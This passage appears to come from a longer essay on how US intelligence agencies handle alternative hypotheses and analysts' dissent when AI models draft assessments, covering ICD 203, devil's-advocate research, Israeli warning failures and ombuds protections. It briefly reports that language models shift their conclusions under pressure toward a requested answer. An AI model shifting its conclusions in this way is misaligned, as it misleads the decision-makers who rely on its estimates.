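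The legal requirement comes from the U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which followed the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate on Iraq. Section 1017 told the director of national intelligence to set up a process for alternative analysis, also called "red-team analysis" in the Act, and to make a person or office responsible for it. Agencies must apply it "as appropriate" to the information and conclusions in their products. Section 1019 provides for regular reviews of finished products by someone who had no part in writing them. The reviewers should check, among other things, whether the products include alternative analyses "where appropriate".

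Under ODNI's fourth tradecraft standard, products should identify and assess plausible alternative hypotheses, especially when a judgment is very uncertain, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious results. For each alternative, writers should address factors such as its assumptions, its likelihood or what it would mean for the United States. They should also list indicators, which are events that, if detected, would make the alternative more or less likely.

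Neither text specifies who should write the alternative or whether anyone has to believe it. This mattered less when people wrote the drafts, because the alternatives were often hypotheses that the author or a colleague had taken seriously before rejecting them. An AI draft may include an alternative that no human had considered before reading the draft.

An analyst who dissents believes her view, so she will notice if the draft states it badly and can answer questions about it. An alternative may be written only because someone asked for one, and when a model writes it to complete a template, nobody does either of these things.

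### How a draft can comply and still leave the analyst out

Suppose the AI draft follows its key judgment, that the group is unlikely to attack the embassy within 60 days, with three alternatives.

| Alternative in the AI draft | Likelihood | Indicator | Could it happen if the group never attacks the embassy in those 60 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group attacks a hotel instead | Unlikely | Members photograph hotel entrances | Yes |
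| The group attacks the embassy later in the year | Roughly even chance | New recruits arrive | Yes |
| A sympathizer attacks a diplomat's car alone | Very unlikely | Threats appear online | Yes |

Each alternative has a likelihood and an indicator, so a reviewer using a checklist would approve the list. But none of the three competes with the key judgment, because all of them could happen without an attack on the embassy in the period the ambassador asked about.

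A better draft would include the hypothesis that the group will attack within 60 days and give it 35%, but it would still leave out the analyst's view. She and the model agree that an attack is possible but disagree about how likely it is, so the reader needs her 60% estimate and her reasons for it. If the draft mentions the hypothesis without the rented flat or the source's record, the ambassador may assume that someone made the best case that an attack is coming and found it weak.

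This can happen even if the model isn't biased against her. If it reached "unlikely" after overlooking the report about the flat, it will probably overlook the report again when it writes the case for an attack.

Asking the model to use more techniques may only make the product look more thorough. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models generate hypotheses, includes instructions for analysts' techniques such as a matrix of competing hypotheses, a check of assumptions and a brainstorming exercise that simulates several perspectives, one of them contrarian. One model could put all of these into a single draft, and a reader could easily mistake the result for the work of several people who had argued with one another.

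### Four ways to produce an alternative

Agencies have three established methods for challenging a judgment, and language models add a fourth.

| Method | What happens | Whose view the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Someone lists the hypotheses, rates each piece of evidence against each one, and ranks them by how little evidence contradicts them | The view of whoever enters the ratings |
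| Devil's advocate | A manager assigns one person to argue against the draft in front of its supporters | Possibly nobody's |
| Red team | A separate group works through the evidence and builds a rival case | The team's, if its members came with that view |
| AI counterargument | Someone prompts a model to argue against the draft | Nobody's |

### Competing hypotheses

Analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed, is one of the best-known structured techniques that agencies teach. The analyst puts hypotheses in columns and evidence in rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent). She sets aside evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. In the usual version she then adds up only the negative ratings, and the hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.

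For the embassy, with invented ratings, the matrix might look like this:

| Evidence | Attack within 60 days | No attack within 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Members rented a flat nearby | +2 | −1 |
| A source described a plan | +2 | 0 |
| Police arrested two members | −2 | +1 |
| **Sum of negative ratings** | **−2** | **−1** |

The method ignores evidence in a hypothesis's favor, so "no attack" ranks first even though two of the three reports point to an attack. Changing two ratings can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the analyst, for the reasons in her dissent, rates the arrests −1 against "attack" and the source's account −1 against "no attack". The totals become −1 for "attack" and −2 for "no attack", and "attack" now ranks first. If a model fills in the matrix, a reviewer who looks only at the totals won't see the disputed judgments, which are in the cells.

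The method makes analysts consider each report against more than one answer, which should help with a neglected report, but the experiments are discouraging. In one, 50 British intelligence analysts estimated which of four fictional tribes a detained man belonged to. Half had just learned the method and had to use it, and they were no more accurate than the other half. A later analysis of the same experiment found that they also made less use of the tribes' relative sizes, which were among the most useful facts they had. In another experiment, mock analysts gave probabilities before and after using the method, and their pooled estimates were more accurate before.

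Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that the earlier evaluations used numerical evidence that participants could assume was perfectly accurate. They tested the method with sources of varying reliability, which is closer to what analysts face. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, a pair of studies, suggests that the usual layout may be a problem, and that putting hypotheses in rows and evidence in columns may work better. It also notes that agencies tend to adopt structured techniques because they look sensible, and rarely test them.

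These experiments measured the accuracy of individual estimates. They did not test whether the matrix helps two people find where they disagree, which may be its best use here. If the analyst and the colleague who approved the draft each filled in a matrix, they could compare the cells and argue about the arrests rather than about the word "unlikely".

### Assigned and authentic dissent

Assigning a devil's advocate adds a person who argues, which the matrix lacks. The Catholic Church created the role in 1587 to bring out everything negative about candidates for sainthood. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist who spent years studying dissent, compared assigned advocates with real dissenters in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

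In the first, which she began in 1998, groups of four used computers to discuss how much to award the victim in a personal injury case. All participants favored a low award, under $150,000. The other members' messages came from a script, and in some groups one of those members argued for a high award. Participants learned either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were the same in both cases. Afterwards, people who had faced a real dissenter listed more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for the position they already held.

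The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it helps if a devil's advocate believes the argument. Groups discussed a management problem with a real dissenter or with one of three kinds of advocate. The group did not know the first advocate's own opinion, knew that the second disagreed with the assigned position, and knew that the third agreed with it. The dissenter and the advocates all used the same script. Only the groups with a real dissenter came up with more solutions. The three kinds of advocate made equally little difference, and even the one known to believe the argument had no measurable effect once the experimenter had asked them to make it.

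That result applies to the embassy case. A manager who knows that the analyst disagrees might ask her to "play devil's advocate" at the next meeting, perhaps to make it easier for her to speak. Her colleagues would then have a reason to treat her real view as a performance. He would do better to say that she disagrees and ask her to explain why. Nemeth thinks people engage less with a devil's advocate because they can't persuade someone playing a part to change position.

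Nemeth measured the number and direction of people's thoughts and the number and quality of their solutions. She didn't measure accuracy, so her experiments can't show that a real dissenter would have led a group to a more accurate forecast. She had also doubted the devil's advocate for years before testing it. But other researchers found something similar using a measure closer to an analyst's work. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), 201 employees and managers worked in groups of three, some of which had members who disagreed from the start. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favorite option. An office that looked mainly for such information would be slow to go back for the report about the flat.

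Assigning a devil's advocate still has some value as a supplement. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) studied groups that repeatedly decided whether to keep investing in a losing course of action. They did so less when members really disagreed and the group also used a devil's advocate. The assigned role may have made it easier for people who already had doubts to express them.

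An assigned argument may also work better if it takes real effort. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff, after choosing a stock, must spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong and then defend them under questioning. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". This is an anecdote about one firm, but the practice is a plausible model for key judgments that nobody happens to dispute.

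### Red teams

A red team has more people and time than a lone devil's advocate. Its members may work from the raw reports without seeing the draft, or they may look for the draft's weakest point. Nemeth is skeptical of red teams too, because members who are playing a role lack authenticity, just as a devil's advocate does. There seems to be little experimental evidence for or against red teams in intelligence.

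Choosing people who already hold the opposing view avoids that problem, but it gives whoever chooses them a lot of influence over the conclusion. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, called Team B, write a rival assessment of Soviet strategic forces. The panel's members were known for seeing Soviet intentions as more threatening than the agency did, and they argued their view with conviction. Several of their estimates, including the future number of Soviet Backfire bombers, later proved much too high. Readers should know how such a team's members were chosen, and they shouldn't assume its conclusions are accurate just because the members believe them.

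### AI counterarguments and relayed dissent

A language model can argue against a draft without the career risk that an analyst might face. It could also pass on a junior analyst's objection without revealing who raised it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested both ideas in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, the full account of the 96-person experiment mentioned earlier.

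They randomly divided 96 Korean participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors' instructions favored safe choices and the junior's favored bold ones. The juniors were told that their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation. Each group spent 20 minutes in a text chat on each of two business decisions, whom to promote to team leader and which contractor to hire. One discussion had no AI. In the other, a model joined in one of two ways:

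- In 12 groups, the model posted a counterargument to the majority view after every eight messages, usually as a question.
- In the other 12, the model also accepted private messages from the junior, rephrased them and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

The researchers counted messages and characters, and asked participants to rate their experience on seven-point scales. The juniors' averages were:

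| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (feeling free to disagree) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Marginalization (feeling excluded) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

When the AI only posted its own counterarguments, juniors were more satisfied, felt less excluded, and felt about as safe as before. One said it helped that somebody else was disagreeing too. Relaying juniors' messages through the AI had the opposite effect. Seniors often discounted what the AI posted, and one admitted, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors felt worse when the group ignored their own argument than when it ignored the AI's. They also found the relay tiring because they had to write privately while following the chat and then wait for the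 AI's next turn. One complained that it had made her idea sound too formal.

In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and colleagues conclude that the relay increased participation, but their evidence is weak. Juniors sent about as many messages as before, and the increase in characters was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither kind of AI support changed who got their way. About 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preference, with or without AI.

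The comparison between the two kinds of support included only 12 juniors in each. The juniors' opinions also came from their instructions, so the experiment tested pressure on people with an assigned view rather than a conviction. Neither decision had a correct answer, so the results can't show whether AI counterarguments would improve a group's judgment. And in an agency, everyone would know about a relay, so colleagues might pay more attention to messages that could be from a person.

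Even so, the experiment is a reason not to use AI to shield dissenters. In the earlier study of moral decisions, people moved toward an AI's view when it gave reasons. In this experiment, the seniors had two colleagues who agreed with them, and they dismissed the AI. If analysts react similarly, they will accept an AI draft that their colleagues support and ignore an AI counterargument to it. An analyst who needs to stay anonymous would probably do better to have a person present her view without naming her.

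### Israel before 1973 and 2023

Israeli military intelligence has gone further than most agencies in assigning people to disagree, yet it has suffered two of the best-known surprises in the history of intelligence. Before the first, in October 1973, its analysts relied on an assumption known as "the concept", which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Days before both countries attacked, Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in the southern command, wrote two papers arguing that an Egyptian military exercise could be cover for an invasion. His superior did not forward them to headquarters.

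After the war, military intelligence set up a small devil's-advocate unit, often called *Ipcha Mistabra*, roughly Aramaic for "on the contrary". Its staff look for flaws in the prevailing assessment, and its head can take their objections directly to the chief of military intelligence. Individual analysts also gained the right to write memos giving a different opinion. ICD 203 gives American analysts no equivalent right.

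Half a century later, the system did not prevent a similar failure. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault from Gaza more than a year before the October 7 attack. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence agency, warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza dismissed the scenario as unrealistic. The analyst insisted that it was a plan for war, but the assessment did not change. Soldiers who monitored the border cameras have also said that their commanders dismissed their reports.

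The devil's-advocate unit's contribution is less clear. According to some Israeli press accounts, it circulated warnings in the weeks before the attack. If so, officials may have reacted much as Nemeth's participants did and discounted the warnings because they came from people whose job is to disagree. If the unit raised no strong objection, it may have shared the assumption that Hamas was deterred. A permanent contrarian has to choose which of hundreds of judgments to challenge, and usually knows less about each one than the specialists do.

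The analyst in Unit 8200 is a harder case for this section's argument, because she plainly believed what she wrote and had evidence for it, yet her dissent also failed. As with Siman-Tov, one superior was able to stop it, and he doesn't seem to have had to answer her evidence in a form his own superiors would read.

Hindsight makes both stories look simpler than they were. Israel had partly mobilized in the spring of 1973 for a war that did not come then, and such false alarms made commanders wary of later warnings. Few people remember the analysts whose warnings came to nothing. But a rule requiring the colonel to reply to the analyst's two main pieces of evidence, and requiring both texts to go to senior officers, would have had very little downside even if she had been wrong.

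### The case for letting AI test many hypotheses

The opinion article in The Cipher Brief that recommends building tradecraft standards into AI tools is more hopeful. It argues that AI makes the analysis of competing hypotheses both more important and more achievable, because software can now do at scale the testing that used to take analysts so long. The time saved could be large. An analyst rating 300 reports against 12 hypotheses would have to make 3,600 ratings, which would take 60 hours at one minute each. In practice, she would cut the list to three or four hypotheses and might drop the correct one.

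A model can also help a dissenter directly. Once the embassy analyst has written that an attack is likely, the model can search thousands of reports for other property the group has rented, which would take her days. Without that help, she may lose the argument only because she ran out of time.

The article also warns that tradecraft can become "performative", and alternatives that take little effort to produce would make this easier. If one model generates and rates 12 hypotheses, the result is still only one opinion, and that opinion may not be stable. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading models and found that those most likely to reach correct conclusions under neutral conditions were often the most easily shifted by pressure toward a particular answer. A model might therefore produce a convincing case for or against an attack, depending on which it was told to argue,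 whatever the evidence.

An office could use this weakness as a test by asking the model for its probability three times, once neutrally and once with a prompt leaning each way. If the answers were 35%, 31% and 38%, the draft's "unlikely" would look fairly stable. If they were 35%, 15% and 65%, readers should know that the estimate depends heavily on the wording of the prompt.

Most of the time savings would remain if a person chose the alternatives and the machine did the part that takes 60 hours. *GroundWork* (2026), which describes a tool for structured argument, divides the work this way in its intelligence example. The analyst writes two competing five-year judgments herself and then evaluates both against a collection of documents. The tool's designers evaluated it with example scenarios and experts' comments, so nobody yet knows whether it improves accuracy.

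### A workable rule

For each key judgment in an AI draft, an agency could require one alternative that meets these conditions:

1. **Who writes it.** An analyst whose prior judgment differed from the draft writes the alternative, marked "held". If she already has a dissent in the product, that counts and she doesn't write it twice. If nobody's prior judgment differed, a manager assigns someone who did not approve the draft, and the text is marked "assigned". The drafting model never writes it.
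2. **When.** She takes a held alternative from her prior judgment and updates it after reading the draft, before coordination begins. An assigned one has to come later, and its writer needs at least half a day and should expect to face questions.
3. **From what evidence.** The writer works from the original reports rather than the model's summary. Software can search for more evidence once a person has stated the view.
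4. **What happens next.** The colleague who approved the draft replies in one or two sentences that address the alternative's main evidence. Lee and colleagues suggest something similar, asking groups to respond to each counterargument before they close a decision.

A reviewer can then use four questions to tell a real alternative from a token one. The right-hand columns apply them to the embassy analyst's view and to the draft's suggestion that the group might attack a hotel.

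| Question | Attack on the embassy is likely | Attack on a hotel instead |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contradict the key judgment? | Yes: 60% against 35% | No |
| Does it use evidence that the draft omits or reads differently? | Yes: the flat and the source | No |
| Would the reader do something different if it were right? | Yes: move the families | Perhaps warn travelers, but the families stay |
| Can someone defend it under questioning? | Yes: the analyst | No |

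An alternative that fails the first question may still be worth printing, since an ambassador would want to know about a threat to hotels, but it shouldn't count toward the requirement. Even if an assigned alternative passes all four questions, the reader should give it less weight than one that an analyst believes, because it doesn't show that anyone doubts the judgment.

Spending half a day on every key judgment would take too long for a daily briefing, so offices should reserve assigned alternatives for the cases ODNI singles out, such as an unlikely event with serious results. For other judgments, they can print a short statement that no analyst recorded a different view, provided at least one analyst recorded a view. Some managers will be tempted to mark an assigned alternative "held" because it looks better. A reviewer can catch this by asking for the writer's prior judgment, which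 should have an earlier time stamp and contain the same view if the writer held it.

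## Protecting the analyst who disagrees

An analyst who files a dissent, or writes an alternative marked "held", goes on record as disagreeing with people who will decide her next assignment. Suppose the embassy analyst's manager tells her to withdraw her dissent. He says the AI draft is good enough, the deadline is tonight, and he will remember who held things up. Arguing about the rented flat won't settle this, so she needs someone outside her chain of command to look at what he did, and some assurance that complaining won't end her career.

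In the American system these are separate jobs. An analytic ombuds hears complaints about bias and method, while inspectors general investigate reprisals.

### What the ombuds can do

ICD 203 lets ODNI's ombuds counsel analysts, conduct arbitration, make recommendations and "as appropriate, initiate inquiries" into problems of tradecraft, politicization or bias. The ombuds can't order anyone to change a sentence, delay publication or discipline a manager. The directive also gives the office no express right to see drafts, emails or software logs, so an inquiry depends partly on people agreeing to hand them over.

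Analysts outside ODNI must try their own agency's procedures first, and every agency head must name a person or office to receive their concerns. An analyst can go to ODNI after exhausting those procedures, or earlier if she believes they won't keep her complaint confidential. Even a careful ombuds may be unable to hide who complained if only one person in the office follows the armed group.

Confidentiality does not extend to significant misconduct or to violations of law or ethics, so the most serious complaints are the most likely to lose it. The directive doesn't specify whether the exception covers the analyst's name or only the facts she reports, so she should ask before handing anything over.

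The ombuds must operate independently and hold no other position in ODNI, but reports to the Deputy Director for Mission Integration. According to ODNI's *Leadership*, the current deputy, Trent Maul, also leads the President's Daily Brief and the NIC. If an analyst complains about an NIC assessment, the ombuds's supervisor is the official responsible for that assessment.

A 2020 law in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title gives the CIA a separate ombudsman, whose duties are firmer on paper.

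| | ODNI ombuds | CIA ombudsman |
|---|---|---|
| When a complaint arrives | May open an inquiry "as appropriate" | Must take reasonable steps to investigate, reach a finding and recommend a remedy |
| Without a complaint | No stated duty to look for problems | Must monitor subjects with a heightened risk of bias |
| Reports to Congress | None in ICD 203 | Yearly on complaints and a staff survey, quarterly on the subjects monitored |
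| Fixed term | None in ICD 203 | None in the law |

It is unclear whether anyone now holds the ODNI post. The leadership page listed no ombuds on November 30, 2026, but it covers only senior officials, so the post may still be filled. The rules above come from the version of ICD 203 online in May 2025. A week before Jay Clayton became director on August 3, Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*, described the ombuds as still inside ODNI and reporting up its chain. It is not publicly clear whether Clayton has changed the rules since.

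### The inquiry into election intelligence

The best public record of an ombuds at work concerns the 2020 presidential election. Analysts at several agencies believed that officials were delaying or distorting assessments of Russian and Chinese interference. In *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* (2021), Barry Zulauf, then the ODNI ombudsman, recalls that all the analysts who spoke to him had first asked their managers for help, and almost none received it. They then went to their own agencies' ombuds, and those from three agencies came to him. He had already started a review when leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for one on October 29.

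Zulauf and his deputy interviewed analysts, managers and senior officials, and promised anonymity to those who asked. They collected emails and compared officials' public statements with the agencies' agreed assessments. The resulting report (ODNI, 2021) is dated January 6, 2021.

Zulauf also had ODNI's tradecraft reviewers evaluate the products published between January and October 2020. They found neither politicization nor a lack of objectivity in the finished texts, but Zulauf found the problems in the editing.

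One NIC memo, published in May 2020, shows why the earlier versions mattered. CIA analysts told Zulauf that the first drafts reflected the agencies' general agreement. The NIC then sent back a revised draft that opened with gaps in the intelligence, which analysts thought "buried the lead" about the threat. The NIC chair who wrote that opening defended it as good tradecraft. Richard Grenell, then acting director of national intelligence, held the memo for weeks, and Zulauf found that it went through what appeared to be politically motivated editing. An inspector who saw only the published memo would have missed the revisions, the dispute over them and the delay.

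Zulauf found nobody who admitted drafting a set of talking points that officials used on March 10, 2020. Most officials told him the points "were drawn from" existing reporting, and he noted their use of the passive voice. If an AI had written the draft, a manager could truthfully say so, and an ombuds would then have to ask who instructed the model and who chose to keep its text.

Pressure came from CIA managers as well as political appointees. The managers pressed NIC officers on loan from the CIA to withdraw support from a memo giving an alternative view of China's activities. Those officers would eventually have to return to the CIA. Zulauf concluded that there had been politicization "from above and below".

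He also criticized analysts. Some who worked on China seemed reluctant to have their analysis brought forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies. He said this would violate the standard of political independence. China and Russia specialists also used the words "influence" and "interference" inconsistently, so similar activities could look different to officials. He thought some analysts might have lost their objectivity because they felt they had to fight to keep others from misusing their work.

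An analyst who complains should therefore expect questions about her own conduct. The embassy analyst's time-stamped prior judgment would help her, because it shows that she relied on the flat and the source before any quarrel with her manager.

The inquiry had two serious weaknesses. Zulauf did not interview Grenell or aides who had left ODNI, because they were no longer under his authority. The report also appeared two months after the election, too late to correct anything officials had read before the vote.

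The report's release also depended on John Ratcliffe, by then director of national intelligence, who had the most reason to stop it. Zulauf and his deputy, Christie Rapetti, told Ratcliffe that in their view he and other leaders had broken the law and intelligence directives. Zulauf had a signed resignation letter in his pocket. Ratcliffe disputed parts of the criticism and insisted that his conclusions about China followed from the intelligence, but he let the report go out unchanged and accepted its recommendations. These included written instructions for departures from normal practice and a ban on "backchannel intimidation tactics" against dissenting views.

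### What whistleblower law covers

An ombuds can't reverse a demotion. Protection from reprisal comes mainly from whistleblower law, which covers a narrower set of complaints.

The National Security Act forbids reprisals against intelligence employees who lawfully report certain kinds of wrongdoing. An employee must reasonably believe that her information shows a violation of a law, rule or regulation, mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She must also report it to a listed recipient, such as a supervisor in her chain of command, an inspector general or a member of a congressional intelligence committee. The list does not name the ombuds, but an agency head or the director of national intelligence can designate other recipients.

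An analytic disagreement probably doesn't qualify. An analyst who says an attack is likely, not unlikely, is making a claim about the armed group, and nobody breaks a rule by getting a forecast wrong. A separate procedure for bringing an "urgent concern" to Congress expressly excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

The analyst has a stronger case if she reports what her manager did. If he changed the judgment to suit a policy, she can point to the 2004 intelligence reform law, which calls for analysis independent of political considerations. If he only wanted to finish on time, she would have to argue that bullying a specialist into approving an AI's answer is mismanagement, and she might lose. An analyst considering either complaint would do well to consult a lawyer with the right clearance and to send the complaint to a listed recipient as well as to the ombuds.

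Losing a security clearance can also end an analyst's career. Curlee, a former CIA analyst who worked on the White House national security staff under Joe Biden and in Donald Trump's second term, notes that a whistleblower can appeal to an advisory panel if an agency revokes her clearance in reprisal. But the agency head can ignore the panel's findings.

### A complaint that falls between two offices

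ODNI's directives create separate routes for complaints about AI and complaints about analysis. Under ICD 505, ODNI has each agency report misuse of AI to its chief AI officer and to oversight offices, with anonymous complaints "when appropriate". Agencies must also respond to inaccurate or unintentionally biased outputs. For analytic bias, however, ICD 505 refers back to ICD 203, where the ombuds handles complaints. The embassy analyst might have any of these complaints:

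| What happened | Where the complaint goes |
|---|---|
| The model overlooked the report about the flat | Chief AI officer, as an inaccurate output |
| The model treats all sources from one region as unreliable | Chief AI officer or an oversight office, as unintended bias |
| Her manager changed the judgment to suit a policy | Her agency's ombuds, then ODNI's |
| Her manager pressed her to accept the AI draft to meet a deadline | Neither directive names this |
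| Her manager told the model which conclusion to favor | The ombuds as bias, and perhaps the chief AI officer as misuse |
| Her manager marked down her appraisal because she complained | An inspector general, if her complaint qualifies for protection |

The fourth row shows a gap in the wording more than a complete lack of authority. An ombuds could treat pressure to accept an AI draft as a "problem of analytic tradecraft", especially since ICD 203 warns analysts about the influence of existing judgments. But an AI office could equally decide that this is a dispute between an analyst and her manager. An ombuds without technical staff might send it back as a software problem.

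Another difficulty, in the fifth row, is that ICD 505 refers repeatedly to *unintended* bias. A manager who deliberately steers a model has caused intended bias, so the rules on biased outputs don't clearly apply to him. His conduct probably counts as "misuse of AI", but the directive doesn't define that term.

ODNI could fix most of this with two sentences. The first would make the ombuds also responsible for handling pressure to accept, or not to challenge, an AI draft. The second would require whichever office receives a mixed complaint to bring in the other office, so that the analyst doesn't have to guess which directive her manager violated.

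### Working through a complaint

Suppose the analyst complains to her agency's ombuds. She doesn't need to prove that an attack is coming. Her complaint can be a page long, with these attachments:

1. her prior judgment and its time stamp;
2. the AI draft as she first saw it;
3. the dissent her manager told her to withdraw;
4. a dated note of what he said, and the names of anyone who heard it;
5. a statement of what she wants, such as the return of her dissent to the product.

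She should send all of this through approved classified systems. Forwarding the draft to a private account to protect herself could give the agency a legitimate reason to discipline her.

The ombuds then needs records that an ordinary reviewer never sees. These include every draft from the model's first output to the published text, the names of those who edited it, the standing instructions to the model, any instructions the analyst's manager typed, the list of documents the model received, and which version of the model was used. The ombuds should also ask for discarded outputs. If the manager ran the model six times, got "likely" in four runs and "unlikely" in two, and circulated one of the "unlikely" drafts, nothing in that draft would show that the others existed.

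Some of these records should exist because ICD 505 requires agencies to make their AI auditable and to keep data traceable between inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". But this doesn't oblige agencies to save every prompt and discarded draft, so an agency that wants useful inquiries should save them automatically, at least for key judgments.

If the records show only that the manager was in a hurry, the ombuds could probably settle the matter in an afternoon. ICD 203 allows arbitration, and the analyst and manager might agree to print the dissent in 80 words and send the product that night. A quick settlement would help the ambassador far more than a thorough report that arrives after the 60 days. If the manager refuses, the ombuds can recommend that his superiors restore the dissent or issue a correction, but they make the final decision.

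Steering the model is more serious. Imagine that the standing instructions contain this line, which reviewers never saw: "Do not judge an attack likely unless two independent sources confirm a date." The ombuds could have a technician run the same model on the same documents 20 times with the line and 20 times without it. If the average estimate were 35% with the line and 55% without it, the instruction would account for about 20 percentage points. (These figures are invented.)

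That result still wouldn't show why the manager wrote the line. Perhaps the office had issued five false alarms in a year and wanted a stricter standard. The ombuds would need to know when he added the line, whether he applied the same standard to other groups, and whether he told anyone. A rule that requires confirmation before the model can use "likely", but not before it can use "unlikely", favors "unlikely". If he added the line in the week that officials announced they wanted to keep the embassy open, the innocent explanation would be much harder to believe.

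The remedy also has to cover more than the embassy assessment, because one instruction can influence every draft the system writes, including those no specialist checked. The agency would need to remove the instruction, find every product written under it, and tell readers which judgments changed when analysts reconsidered them. In most cases nobody would have complained, because analysts outside that office couldn't know the instruction existed.

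Deliberate steering may also count as "significant misconduct", in which case the ombuds might be unable to keep the complaint confidential. The analyst would then be most exposed when the inquiry mattered most. Saved logs would help protect her, because the ombuds could rely on them without making her the main witness.

### Testing the protections in 2025 and 2026

There is no public case of an analyst complaining that a manager pushed her to accept an AI draft, but disputes over human-written intelligence have tested the same protections since 2025.

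In early 2025 the White House asked the NIC whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang Tren de Aragua inside the United States. Curlee writes that she assigned the task as an official on the national security staff. The NIC concluded that such direction was unlikely, which undercut the administration's legal case for using the Alien Enemies Act. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* reports that the chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told the council to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it "against the DNI or POTUS". The revision softened the language but kept the judgment. In May, within days of the assessment's public release, Gabbard fired the council's acting chair and his deputy.

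Gabbard's deputy chief of staff said that the two were "Biden holdovers" and that Gabbard had removed them for "politicizing intelligence". An ombuds inquiry would have been an obvious way to test any evidence ODNI had that they had slanted the assessment, but neither Curlee nor Just Security mentions one. The ombuds's task is to protect the objectivity of analysis, and here the judgment survived but the people responsible for it lost their posts. A junior analyst watching this would raise her estimate of the penalty for dissent, *L* in the earlier model. If *L* rose from 3 to 10, her threshold for objecting to an AI draft would rise from 0.67 to 0.85.

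The CIA's retraction or revision of 19 products in February 2026 raises the separate question of who should decide that published analysis is biased. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board identified the products, and an internal review led by Deputy Director Michael Ellis then agreed that they fell short. The agency published redacted versions of three, which covered women in white extremist movements, pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa, and contraceptive shortages during the pandemic. Its announcement doesn't mention the CIA ombudsman.

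In The Signal's *CIA retracts intelligence reports, citing political bias* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised CIA Director Ratcliffe for "correcting the record". Cotton said earlier administrations had mixed intelligence and politics far too often. The committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner, objected to the role of political appointees. In his office's *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), he argued that intelligence professionals should make such judgments.

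The three published products give the critics some support. In The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, a former executive reviewer of the President's Daily Brief found that the products made clear judgments, cited reporting and recommended no policy. An article in Lawfare notes that the product on extremism discussed two groups that Trump's own 2018 counterterrorism strategy had named. But a product on a legitimate subject can still be biased, and outsiders can't judge the 16 that remain secret.

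The public evidence for these retractions is thin, but the administration's general case is stronger. Zulauf's report supports the claim that some analysts let their dislike of a policy affect their work. Even Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe's 2025 review of the assessment of Russian interference in 2016 found real problems, including a compressed timeline and the inclusion, over senior analysts' objections, of the Steele dossier, a collection of allegations about Trump. She adds that the assessment had stood up to a bipartisan Senate review.

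Complaints of distortion predate Trump. The Intercept (2024) describes a 2015 survey at US Central Command in which over 65% of respondents believed their analysis had been suppressed or distorted. The possible causes included politicization, editorial disagreement and conflict with existing analytic positions, so the figure doesn't show that 65% faced political pressure. It does suggest that people were overriding analysts in favor of an established answer long before AI models could generate one.

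The critics' strongest argument is that correcting bias doesn't require firing or publicly denouncing the people who wrote the analysis. Curlee points to clearance revocations and the criminal referral of former CIA director John Brennan as signs that the administration wanted to punish dissent. She openly argues for reform and was closely involved in one of the cases. But an administration that only wanted better analysis could have published its reasons, kept the original dissents and let career reviewers apply the same test to products it liked.

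The ombuds's chain of command has also been unstable. *Acting DNI Pulte forces out top Gabbard deputy Will Ruger*, in Jewish Insider, cites CBS News reporting that Bill Pulte, as acting director of national intelligence, forced out Ruger, the Deputy Director for Mission Integration, in a series of cuts at ODNI in 2026. The report doesn't connect his removal to an ombuds inquiry, but it shows how quickly an acting director can replace the official the ombuds reports to.

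At least one part of the CIA's system, the ombudsman's annual survey, seems to be working. It found that the number of employees worried about political influence on analysis had risen significantly since Trump returned to office, according to a story by The Atlantic's Shane Harris quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence*. Harris relied on people familiar with the unpublished results. The survey was voluntary and he didn't know how many people had answered, so employees with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

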